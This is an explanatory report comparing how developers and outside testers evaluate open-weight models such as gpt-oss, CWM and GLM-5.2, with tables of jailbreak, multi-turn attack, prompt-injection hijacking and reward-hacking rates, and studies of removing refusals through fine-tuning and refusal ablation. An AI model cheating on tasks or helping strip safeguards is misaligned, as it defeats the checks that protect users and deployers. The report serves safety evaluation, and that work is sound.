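The missing rule matters because the biology results were mixed. On tacit knowledge, every model OpenAI tested beat the 63% baseline and none beat the 80% one, so the choice of baseline decides whether all of them or none of them count as above expert level. METR counted o3 as above expert level on all of the four biology tests OpenAI had used before except ProtocolQA, which fits the lower baseline. One outside recommendation was to drop ProtocolQA from the thresholds because it imperfectly reflects real laboratory troubleshooting. OpenAI refused, saying that this would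 leave a major gap. Had it agreed, the new TroubleshootingBench would have been the only main test on which o3 and the altered gpt-oss were clearly below the experts.

OpenAI has a good safety reason to withhold a model trained to help with biological threats, but publishing a pass threshold seems unlikely to help an attacker. METR suggests that a developer could update its thresholds regularly and share them with the public or outside reviewers before each evaluation.

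### Which claims an outsider can check

The gpt-oss documents contain several kinds of claim, and access to the weights helps with some much more than others.

| OpenAI's claim | What an outsider can do | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The released model's scores on public benchmarks | Rerun them on the downloaded weights | Some details of OpenAI's test harness |
| The released model's refusal rates | Test refusals with other prompts | OpenAI's test conversations and graders |
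| Further training removes refusals without reducing ability | Test an uncensored copy or make one | OpenAI's altered version |
| The worst-case scores in biology and cybersecurity | Fine-tune a new version, at considerable cost | The altered models, most of the training data and OpenAI's training system |
| The altered model is below High | Compare published scores with expert baselines | The thresholds and the rule for combining them |
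| The release adds little to other open-weight models | Compare the models on public tests | OpenAI's private biology questions |

The claims that are easiest to reproduce are among the least relevant to severe harm. SimpleQA is a public set of short factual questions, so anyone can check OpenAI's report that gpt-oss-120b gave a wrong answer 78% of the time without web access. Outside researchers can't rerun the tacit-knowledge test because OpenAI and its partner have never published the questions.

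Wallace and colleagues ran their evaluations on a near-final version of gpt-oss-120b rather than the released model. They say the two have similar capabilities, which is plausible, but an outsider cannot compare them. They also left the smaller gpt-oss-20b out of the fine-tuning study because it was less capable.

For a company building a product, the ordinary safety tests in the card may matter more than the worst-case study. On OpenAI's older set of prohibited requests, gpt-oss-120b avoided unsafe answers 100% of the time in the category of non-violent illegal activity. On a newer set of longer conversations, which was designed to be harder, it did so 69% of the time. OpenAI says the older set is saturated and that it plans to stop publishing those results. A company that saw only the 100% figure would badly overestimate the model's safety. The card doesn't include the conversations or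 graders needed to repeat the harder test.

The card also reports a weakness in following system prompts. In one test, the system prompt told the model not to say a certain phrase unless a secret condition was met, and users tried to trick it into saying the phrase. The larger gpt-oss model resisted 78% of the time, compared with 92% for o4-mini. OpenAI warns that developers who deploy gpt-oss may be less able to prevent jailbreaks through the system prompt than OpenAI is with o4-mini. Deployers can investigate this weakness in an afternoon with their own prompts, which they can't do with the worst-case scores.

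### Meta's case for Code World Model

Meta took a simpler approach with Code World Model (CWM), an open-weight programming model with 32 billion weights. The technical report, *CWM* (2025), summarises the safety findings, and Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives them in full. Meta compared CWM with three open-weight models that were already available and concluded that releasing it was unlikely to add meaningfully to cybersecurity, chemical or biological risks. This comparative safety argument depends on how CWM performs relative to other models, not on whether it is harmless.

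| Test (% correct or solved) | CWM | gpt-oss-120b | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen3-Coder | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking challenges) | 25.0 | 27.5 | 17.5 | 25.0 | – |
| WMDP-cyber (hazardous knowledge) | 63.6 | 61.4 | 70.5 | 69.0 | – |
| Virology troubleshooting | 23.8 | 40.7 | 27.3 | 25.7 | 22.0 |
| Human pathogens | 31.2 | 48.1 | 39.4 | 33.2 | 31.0 |
| Molecular biology | 32.7 | 47.4 | 41.8 | 38.5 | 33.0 |
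| BioLP-Bench (errors in lab protocols) | 17.7 | 25.0 | 15.9 | 12.5 | – |

CWM never had the highest score, which supports Meta's low-risk finding. But it roughly matched human experts on all three SecureBio tests (virology, human pathogens and molecular biology), so the finding relies on other models being stronger. If OpenAI had not released gpt-oss, CWM would have had the highest score on BioLP-Bench, though its lead over Llama 4 is small enough to be noise.

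Meta did not fine-tune CWM to imitate an attacker because, it explained, its evaluation assumed a malicious user who was not an expert in developing language models. That assumption is weak for open weights, because a non-expert can download a version that an expert has already altered. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point more generally, noting that once one person has made a harmful version through malicious fine-tuning, it can spread to many users. Meta acknowledges that CWM sometimes described how to solve a hacking challenge without attempting it, possibly because of its safety training, and that malicious fine-tuning would make the assessment more complete. It says it plans to include such tests in future.

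The omission weakens a comparison less than it would weaken a claim that CWM lacks dangerous abilities, since attackers can fine-tune the other three models too. But the comparison could still be misleading if CWM gained more from fine-tuning than the others, and Meta has no data on that.

Meta's report is easier to check than OpenAI's worst-case study. Meta tested the models without first training them as an attacker might, used mostly public benchmarks, and listed the system prompts and main settings for each one. A deployer with enough computing power could repeat much of the work, but Meta kept some tests private, including its own biology questions and a set of software exploitation tasks.

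According to the report, Meta also ran three of the SecureBio tests that OpenAI had used, including the same 101 text-only virology questions, so at least one other developer has access to them. On Cybench, Meta noticed that gpt-oss-120b sometimes gave general advice instead of carrying out the attack, and suggested that these "soft refusals" might help explain why the model solved none of the hardest challenges. Wallace and colleagues had reported that the model never refused in their cybersecurity tests, but the two teams used different challenges and software, and may have defined refusal differently. If Wallace and colleagues counted only explicit refusals, both findings could be correct, but a low score from the released model would then be weaker evidence of low ability.

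### Later open-weight releases

As of the August 2026 version of their paper, Casper and colleagues still knew of no other release with tests that matched those for gpt-oss. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel note in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks of gpt-oss without presenting comparable evaluations. They also criticise OpenAI for judging its model against a changing standard, under its own internal framework and without external oversight. Outside experts did review the methods, but they had no say in the decision to release the model.

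The same article reports that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss with the refusals removed have appeared since its release. This part of OpenAI's threat model was therefore realistic, and cheaper to carry out than the seven-figure budget might suggest. OpenAI later published two fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss for classifying content under a safety policy, described in Neowin's *OpenAI unveils new open-weight models for AI safety*. The original study did not test these two models, but it gives some indication of their worst-case abilities.

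Meta resumed releasing open-weight models on 10 August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, a model of about 30 billion weights derived from its larger Muse model, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). Meta's model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B*, rates the model's chemical and biological risk as moderate or lower. Such a rating gives a deployer the developer's conclusion but does not replace scores from an altered model.

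Other developers may come to accept the need for stricter tests. Z.AI, a Chinese developer, mentioned no tampering tests in its documentation for GLM-4.5, but it helped to write the framework by Tse and colleagues. They argue that open-weight developers should be more conservative than closed developers in setting the capability levels that trigger further evaluation.

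## Independent retests of released models

Z.ai published little about the safety of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it released on 16 June 2026. The company reported no results on cyberattacks, safeguards or the security of agents, according to *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models. Agents are models that work through a task in many steps with tools such as email. At least six outside organisations have tested GLM-5.2, so it is a good case for judging how far outside tests can make up for results a developer didn't publish.

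### GLM-5.2's abilities

CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights from Hugging Face and ran the model on its own cloud servers. One of its cyber tests, ExploitBench, requires a model to turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. GLM-5.2 earned 21.4% of the available points, compared with 38.1% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 40.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On a set of difficult capture-the-flag challenges, GLM-5.2 scored 39.3%, Opus 4.8 scored 48.4% and GPT-5.5 scored 70.5%. CAISI combined these results with older tests and placed GLM-5.2 about level with Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier.

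The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) used different tests and came to nearly the same conclusion. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, AISI gave GLM-5.2 five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. The model matched Opus 4.6 at all four levels of difficulty. AISI also tested it in simulated company networks, including one with a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, finishing about level with Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has few such networks. It also can't tell whether a stalled model lacked hacking skill or failed to sustain a long plan.

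The security company Irregular saw the same pattern when it tested a copy of GLM-5.2 that it hosted itself. In *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026), the model solved three short tasks that required several exploitation steps, but none of the multi-stage scenarios or open-ended research problems. Irregular rated the model as similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but less reliable.

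Three organisations using separate tests therefore agree to within a few months on how capable GLM-5.2 is. This is stronger evidence than three reruns of a single test, because a flaw in one set of questions is unlikely to appear in the other two. However, it doesn't confirm any claim by Z.ai, because the company had published no cyber results.

CAISI could check some of the general scores that Z.ai published. It reproduced those for GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and for the AIME 2026 mathematics competition. It also agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding. However, CAISI's results don't support Z.ai's claim that the model ranks roughly between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On PortBench, CAISI's private test of translating programs from one language to another, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%. CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly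 weaker on this test than even the older Opus 4.6.

The gap to Opus 4.8 was 19 points on PortBench but only 12 on SWE-bench Verified, a public coding benchmark. Contamination of the public benchmark could explain the difference, although the two tests also require different skills.

### DeepSeek and Kimi models

In April 2026, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading models. AISI later estimated a gap of five months on short cyber tasks. The estimates are compatible because CAISI's combined results from several subjects, while AISI's covered only cyber. On AISI's simulated network, V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a closed model seven months older that was not among the leaders.

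An earlier CAISI evaluation, from September 2025, found that DeepSeek's models lagged behind US models in performance, cost, security and adoption. DeepSeek had published little that outsiders could compare with such findings. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists no dangerous-capability tests by the company for its R1 model.

CAISI tested GLM-5.2's safeguards and included Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek's V4 as comparisons. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models in the test, but much more often than the US ones. It also seemed harder to hijack than the other open-weight models, meaning that text planted in its emails or documents was less likely to make it carry out an attacker's task.

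### Different findings on refusals

CAISI sent 30 openly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks to GLM-5.2, which refused most of them. CAISI then gave the model ten ExploitBench tasks, which involve building real attacks but have no stated criminal motive, and it refused none. A company that knew only the first result would think the model usually refuses to help with hacking. The first sample is also small. Even if the model had refused all 30 requests, its true refusal rate could still be as low as about 88%.

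SaferAI, a non-profit, published its own evaluation of GLM-5.2 in August 2026. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the model refused none of SaferAI's offensive cyber tasks and none of its dual-use biology tasks, which have both legitimate and harmful applications. This appears to contradict CAISI's finding that the model refused most malicious requests, but it fits the result on the ten ExploitBench tasks. Both testers found that GLM-5.2 does dangerous technical work when it isn't told the purpose is harmful.

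SaferAI tested the model through Z.ai's API, where the company can add filters, while CAISI used downloaded weights. The model refused nothing through the API, so the weights alone could hardly have refused less. But if SaferAI had recorded many refusals, those refusals might have come from the filters, and a deployer could not have assumed that its own copy would refuse too.

Comparisons with closed models need similar care. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber benchmark on it, so any ranking of the two models' cyber abilities is incomplete. CAISI avoided this problem by testing US models twice. It measured capability on versions of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with the external safeguards switched off, and refusals on the public configuration with the safeguards on. It ran the open-weight models without any added filter. The refusal comparison is fair for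 a company choosing between a hosted product and an open-weight model with no filter, but it does not show which developer trained its model to refuse more reliably. A deployer that adds a good filter should also get better results than CAISI's figures suggest.

Z.ai disclosed more about the next version, GLM-5.3. When it announced the model in August 2026, it reported a score of 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws, and said it would withhold the weights for two weeks to strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). An assessment CAISI published on 17 September supports the general claim that the model has strong cyber abilities.

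*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic, reports that simple attacks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts but never succeeded against safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic sells competing models, so it has a commercial interest in that contrast. However, the GLM-5.3 result is in line with what CAISI and SaferAI, which do not sell models, had found for GLM-5.2.

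### Cisco's eight models

Most refusal tests consist of single questions, but real users can keep talking. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues at Cisco, 2025) compared single prompts with longer conversations. The researchers sent 1,024 hostile prompts to each of eight open-weight models, each prompt in a separate conversation. They then had an AI attacker pursue harmful goals over conversations that usually lasted five to ten turns. The figures are the percentages of attacks that succeeded.

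| Model | Single prompt | Whole conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.97 | 92.78 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16.70 | 87.02 |
| Qwen3-32B | 12.70 | 86.18 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 18.07 | 79.65 |
| Phi-4 | 6.35 | 54.20 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 7.42 | 48.36 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 6.35 | 39.66 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 15.33 | 25.86 |

Attacks spread over a conversation succeeded against every model more often than single prompts did. The abstract gives the increase as 2 to 10 times, but the table shows a range of about 1.7 to 8.5. The models also ranked differently, with Gemma 3 1B among the weaker ones on single prompts but the most resistant over a conversation. Chang and colleagues attribute that resistance to Google's attention to safety training. The model's small size could also explain it, because a model with only one billion weights may lose track of a long exchange or be unable to produce what the attacker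 wants. Testing several sizes of the same model, as Chang and colleagues recommend, would help to separate these explanations.

Cisco's results can be compared directly with a developer's figures only for gpt-oss-20b. OpenAI's card gives refusal rates of 96.0% to 98.2% under jailbreaks, so between 1.8% and 4.0% of attacks succeeded. Cisco's success rate for single prompts was 6.35%, which Chang and colleagues call roughly consistent. Because the prompts were different, Cisco's result neither reproduces nor contradicts OpenAI's. Cisco's 39.66% success rate for attacks in conversations is more useful to someone building a chatbot, but Chang and colleagues cite no matching figure from OpenAI. They also note that Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral did not discuss safety or security in their technical reports.

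There are several reasons to treat the study's results with caution. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old OpenAI model, both conducted the conversations and judged whether they had succeeded. Chang and colleagues warn of false positives and negatives and say that a replication may give different results. The paper also reports 499 conversations "across all models", or about 62 per model, although its design of 96 harmful goals and five strategies would require 480 for each. If 62 is right, the result for gpt-oss-20b has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, compared with about four if Cisco held 499 conversations with each model. The differences between Mistral and Gemma would hold in either case, but the order of models with similar results might not.

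Cisco ran the tests with a product it sells, and the paper recommends that companies buy such products. This gives Cisco a reason to prefer tests that models fail, though it doesn't make the numbers wrong.

### Comparing open and closed models

The security company Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker in December 2026 with 17 benchmarks. The company says it funds its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. iAfrica reports that open-weight models were generally easier to manipulate than closed ones. On prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon was compromised within 15 attacks 2.3% of the time. The rate was 94.3% for Nvidia's open Nemotron 3.5 Super VL and 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. Gray Swan developed 12 of its benchmarks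 with Nvidia, but Nvidia's model did worst on this test, so the partnership doesn't seem to have skewed the result in Nvidia's favor.

The division between open and closed models was less clear for reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. Open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst, but closed models from xAI and Google also did badly, with Grok 4.7 cheating 50.9% of the time and Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%. Google had one model at the top of one test and another near the bottom of the other, so a deployer cannot infer much about a model from its developer or from whether its weights are public.

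*10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* finds that open-weight models are generally about as safe as closed ones, except on biological risks, where open-weight models scored notably lower. It covers a broad range of models, including closed ones well behind the leaders. CAISI and SaferAI compared GLM-5.2 with the best-protected US products, which made a large gap more likely.

### Why honest testers get different numbers

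Scores can change greatly without anyone changing the model or misreporting a result. In 2024, Meta published CyberSecEval 2, a set of security tests, with scores for several developers' models. The best score was 0.05 out of 1.00 on tests involving buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error, and 0.24 on tests of more advanced memory corruption. Two months later, Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for software flaws, reported in *Project Naptime* that it had reached 1.00 and 0.76 on the same tests.

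Google let the models reason at length and make several independent attempts, and gave them a code browser, a debugger and a way to run their own scripts. Anyone relying on Meta's figures would have thought that language models could barely do this work. Researchers often use the term "elicitation gap" for the difference between a model's measured performance and what it could do with better elicitation.

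Recent testers know that their tests can underestimate models, but they have not eliminated the problem. AISI made no special effort to optimise the open-weight models and says its results probably underestimate them slightly. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without Z.ai's recommended prompt, which only tells the model how to format its answer. A tester who left out the prompt could have reported the lower scores and accused Z.ai of exaggerating.

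The test harness can matter as much as the choice of model. The security company Semgrep tested how well AI systems find a common flaw that lets users reach other people's data. It scored them with F1, a measure that falls if a system misses real flaws or reports false ones. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* reports scores of 39% for GLM-5.2, 37% and 28% for two configurations of Anthropic's Claude Code, and 53% to 61% for Semgrep's own purpose-built system. The two Claude Code configurations differed by nine points, while GLM-5.2 led the better one by two. GLM-5.2 therefore beat Claude in those configurations but might not in others.

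Scores also depend on the number of attempts. If each of Gray Swan's 15 attacks had the same, independent chance of success, Nemotron's 94.3% would correspond to about 17% for a single attack. A developer that tried each attack once could truthfully report 17% for the same model. Similarly, DeepSeek V4 Pro sometimes refused AISI's tasks, but the refusals did not persist over a few more tries.

Safety results also depend on how much effort attackers make. CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks on GLM-5.2, and none succeeded. It then used an automated system to develop attacks tailored to each model, and GLM-5.2 withstood fewer rounds of these than the US closed models did. If Z.ai had published only the first result, it could have advertised that every attempt to hijack the model had failed.

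Graders are another source of disagreement. In a joint exercise by several governments' institutes, described by AISI, AI graders were more lenient than human ones because they missed nuances and inconsistencies, and different AI graders disagreed with each other. Results also depend on what counts as a failure. CAISI recorded both whether GLM-5.2 complied with a request and how much relevant detail it gave. Jailbreaks often reduced the detail, so a tester who counted only compliance could overstate what an attacker gains. CAISI's biology test measured compliance and detail but not whether the answers were correct.

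A deployer comparing two published scores should therefore look for these settings before concluding that a model has changed or that someone has misreported.

### Whether retests make developers' reports unnecessary

Some defenders of open weights argue that a developer's own safety report matters less when anyone can test the model. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, made a related argument in a July 2026 letter, saying that open models let people find and fix vulnerabilities. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes the letter and a reply by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who thought open weights were at least as likely to make safeguards harder to develop.

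Z.ai had published nothing on the cyber abilities of GLM-5.2, but two governments measured them within weeks of the model's release, without needing the company's permission. The US government's CAISI could choose the exact version and settings, whereas a tester of a closed model depends on the developer for a copy without filters. Outsiders can still test closed products through an API. The non-profit FAR.AI found hundreds of jailbreaks that work across many requests in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

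Outsiders can test a public model only after its release. CAISI completed its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after Z.ai published the weights. The full document cites a share price valuation from 17 July, so it came out at least a month after the weights. SaferAI's results followed in August. Cisco tested gpt-oss-20b about three months after its release and Mistral Large 2 more than a year after. A company that adopts a model in its first week therefore has no retest to consult. Reporting a flaw to the developer may not help. Mindgard, a security firm, spent a week getting Kimi K2.6 to produce dangerous information about weapons and attacks, then told Moonshot and received no reply. Even a corrected version would not have replaced the copies already downloaded.

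Independent retests also cover few models. Published accounts of tests by CAISI, AISI, SaferAI, Irregular, Cisco, Gray Swan, Anthropic and the cloud company Ubicloud name only about 15 recent open-weight models, all in the form their developers released. By comparison, the survey of model cards by Chae and colleagues covered the 500 most-downloaded models on one site. Testers choose the most capable or best-known models, which makes sense for severe risks but doesn't help a company using a small or specialised model.

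Ubicloud's *AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), commissioned from the firm Superagent, says that dedicated independent safety studies of open-weight models "barely exist". It found that Opus 4.8 did better than all three models. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* makes the broader criticism that hundreds of public benchmarks measure what models can do, but almost nothing systematic measures whether they are safe.

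Regularly updated rankings could improve coverage. On 1 December, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced one that combines four public tests with a private company's own test of whether refusals hold under attack. It also checks whether models answer harmless requests, so a developer can't do well by training its model to refuse everything. Such a ranking helps a company shortlist models. Gray Swan co-founder Zico Kolter had the same use in mind when he said companies hosting an open-weight model themselves want to know that it behaves reasonably by default.

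Many companies could afford the computing needed to run their own tests. AISI estimates that one long run on its simulated network costs $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro at the developers' advertised prices, so the ten runs it used would cost about $460 and $12. Hosting the model is a bigger obstacle. GLM-5.2 has about 750 billion weights, which at one byte each would not fit on five of the H200 chips that CAISI used. A company can rent access from a hosting service instead, but then it tests that service's configuration, which CAISI warns may give different results, especially for safeguards.

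The tests themselves are harder to obtain. Four of CAISI's tests are private, including those on hijacking, cyber refusals and biology, and Cisco drew its single prompts from a proprietary database. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), keeping misuse tests secret may reduce the risk of spreading dangerous information, but it makes it harder to verify the tests' quality or compare their findings. A deployer who cannot rerun the developer's tests often cannot rerun the outside evaluator's either, and has to decide which organisation to trust.

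Retesters also need the developer's documentation. CAISI used Z.ai's recommended settings and mathematics prompt, and confirmed that its copy of the model was working properly by reproducing two of Z.ai's published scores in science and mathematics. It had no published refusal rate to reproduce, and the two scores might not have revealed a faulty setting in its safeguard tests. If a developer published one refusal test with its questions, settings and grader, every later tester, including a deployer with a modest budget, could check its own setup against a known result.

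## Experiments that change a model after it was tested

Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, publishes reference results that others can use to check their setups, though these measure accuracy rather than refusals. Users of its K2 Thinking model had often reported odd benchmark scores, even though they were running the weights Moonshot had released. A published result may therefore not hold for a deployer's copy even if nobody has altered the model, and altering it makes a mismatch more likely.

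### Hosting, chat templates and compression

According to Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, many of the odd scores came from the wrong settings for temperature and top-p, which control how randomly the model chooses words. Moonshot then compared its own service with those of other companies that host the model and found widespread differences, but it gives no figures for individual companies. An earlier Moonshot project, *K2 Vendor Verifier*, had found "significant differences" in tool calls, the requests a model makes to outside programs such as a search engine. According to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, the check replays a fixed set of prompts through a host's service and compares the tool calls with those from Moonshot's own.

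The chat template, a file that turns a conversation into the single text the model reads, can also cause a mismatch. *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, from the project behind vLLM, a program for running models, recommends copies of Kimi K2 that include later updates to the template. A company that downloaded K2 before an update and one that downloaded it afterwards could have the same weights but see different behaviour.

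A template can also affect safety results. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of Llama 3 that other researchers had trained to lose knowledge useful for biological weapons. The model scored about 25% on a multiple-choice test of that knowledge, no better than guessing. When Qi and colleagues put the same questions in Llama's usual chat format and took the answers from the model's full replies instead of from its first letter, the score rose above 45%. They did not change the weights, but they changed both the format and the way of reading the answers, so the template may not account for the whole increase.

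Moonshot's current checks would not catch a problem of this kind. They cover settings, reading text in images, understanding pictures, mathematics, tool calls and programming. A host could pass all six and still serve a model that refuses less often than the original, for instance because the host added its own system prompt. Gringras's experiments with scaffolds, described earlier, suggest that such additions could raise or lower a safety score. Moonshot also competes with the hosts it checks, so it benefits when customers distrust them. However, it has published most of the tests for others to run. A full run took about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics processors each.

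Compression introduces small rounding errors throughout a model. Moonshot includes a mathematics competition in its checks partly because long answers reveal compression damage that short benchmarks miss, but it does not report how large the damage is. If the same holds for safety, a compressed copy could match the original on single harmful requests and still behave differently in a long conversation or agent task. Deployers should therefore include some long exchanges when they compare a compressed copy with the original.

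### Fine-tuning for ordinary tasks

Fine-tuning deliberately changes a model's weights, and it can remove refusals even when nobody intends it to. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues at FAR.AI (2025) trained Llama and Qwen models on 50 or 1,000 conversations in which every answer was safe. Many of those answers explicitly refused harmful requests. The researchers then asked each model 283 questions about biological weapons and recorded how often it complied.

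| Model | Original | After 50 safe examples | After 1,000 safe examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2% | 34% | 26% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 74% | 86% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3% | 60% | 77% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 74% | 66% | 59% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 43% | 94% | 91% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 21% | 97% | 94% |

A company that fine-tuned the 8B Llama model in this way and then quoted the original refusal rate would greatly overstate how often the fine-tuned model refuses requests. The smallest Qwen model became slightly less compliant, but it had refused few requests to begin with.

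These results may overstate what would happen at a careful company. The fine-tuned models also became worse at answering harmless trivia questions. Training on 50 examples lowered the rated quality of the 8B Llama model's answers from 93% to 83%, and the 1B model's from 80% to 65%. A company that checks its product before launch might notice such a drop and train more gently.

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) applied nine kinds of tampering, two of which were fine-tuning on harmless data, to 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion weights. To limit damage to the models' general abilities, they discarded any altered copy whose score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, had fallen by more than 10% of its original value. They scored the remaining copies' answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more compliant, specific and convincing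 answers. Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.35 after fine-tuning on harmless data and 0.85 after malicious tampering.

Harmless training therefore did less damage than an attack, but it still weakened safeguards in models that remained useful. The 0.35 is closer to a worst case than a typical result, because Hossain and colleagues tried 40 training configurations for each method and kept the most harmful result. A company that fine-tunes once, with settings chosen for its own task, may weaken the safeguards less.

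### Derivatives that people have published

Laboratory experiments can't show what people who share fine-tuned models produce. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, tested public derivatives of two small models, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B. They filtered about 2,700 derivatives of four small models by the quality of their documentation, then picked a varied set by hand. They ran 15 public benchmarks on each derivative and its original. The table gives some of the changes in percentage points, and negative numbers mean the derivative did worse than the original.

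| Derivative | Resisting harmful requests | Answering harmless requests | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis-SFT-DPO (Llama) | −14.2 | −0.8 | −12.5 |
| Abliterated (Llama) | −1.9 | −2.0 | −1.9 |
| Vikhr-Instruct (Llama) | +6.2 | −0.5 | −5.4 |
| Sushi-Coder (Qwen) | −13.5 | −9.0 | −16.9 |
| hh_harmful (Qwen) | −2.7 | −18.6 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-FC (Qwen) | +18.5 | −29.7 | −0.6 |

On average, the eight Llama models in the comparison lost 4.9 points on resisting harmful requests. But one of the eight is the base model that Meta trained to follow instructions to make the original, so it isn't a derivative. Without it, the average loss falls to about 3.1 points, and the average loss on a separate measure of resisting cyber misuse falls from 4.8 points to 0.6. The four Qwen derivatives scored 0.7 points higher on safety on average, which a deployer who looked only at that score might take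 for an improvement, but they did 20 points worse at answering harmless requests.

The spread matters more to a deployer than the averages. Among the Qwen derivatives alone, it runs from a loss of 13.5 points to a gain of 18.5, and a derivative's name or purpose doesn't reveal where in that range it falls. "Abliterated" is a common label for models whose makers have removed refusals, yet the abliterated Llama model in this sample lost only 1.9 points. By contrast, when Dombrowski and colleagues removed refusals from the same Llama model, its compliance with questions about biological weapons rose from 2% to 67%. The maker of the model in the sample may have removed refusals badly. The two results are also hard to compare because Han and Takahashi averaged scores over several kinds of test, including jailbreaks and hidden instructions.

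Inspecting the weights did not help much either. Han and Takahashi measured how closely each derivative's internal signal for refusal matched the original model's, but the match was only weakly related to the overall loss across their tests. Sushi-Coder lost a great deal despite a close match. A deployer therefore has to test the copy it intends to use.

The study cannot show how common these losses are, because Han and Takahashi favoured well-documented models and deliberately included some unsafe ones. They also relied on three AI judges, two of which were small models. They found that a correction taken from the original model could restore some of what the derivatives had lost. It raised the Llama group's score on harmful requests by about 8.5 points, more than the average loss, with little change in general ability or over-refusal. The trade-offs were sharper on Qwen. They do not claim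 that the correction would withstand someone with access to the weights, but it might suit a company that wants its own chatbot to refuse more reliably.

### Deliberate removal of safeguards

Dombrowski and colleagues designed their toolkit to measure how much danger a model's refusals conceal. They estimate a model's "effective dangerous capability" by multiplying two numbers:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy on hazardous-knowledge questions × compliance with dangerous requests

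The accuracy comes from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Its questions are harmless enough that models rarely refuse them. The compliance rate comes from a separate set of openly dangerous questions. The safety gap is the product of accuracy and compliance rate after someone removes the safeguards, minus the same product before.

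For example, the original Llama 3.1 8B answered 73% of the biology questions correctly and complied with 0% of the dangerous requests, so its effective dangerous capability was 0.73 × 0 = 0. The researchers then used refusal ablation, which edits the weights to suppress the model's internal signal for refusal without further training. The edited model answered 74% of the questions correctly, almost the same as before, but complied with 98% of the requests. Its effective dangerous capability was therefore 0.74 × 0.98 = 0.73, and the safety gap was also 0.73.

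The researchers also removed safeguards by fine-tuning on a small set of harmful requests paired with compliant answers. The table shows the formula applied to their biology results for that method, with rounded figures.

| Model | Before | After | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
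| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.38 | 0.23 | −0.15 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.03 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.32 | 0.73 | 0.41 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.16 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.18 | 0.77 | 0.60 |

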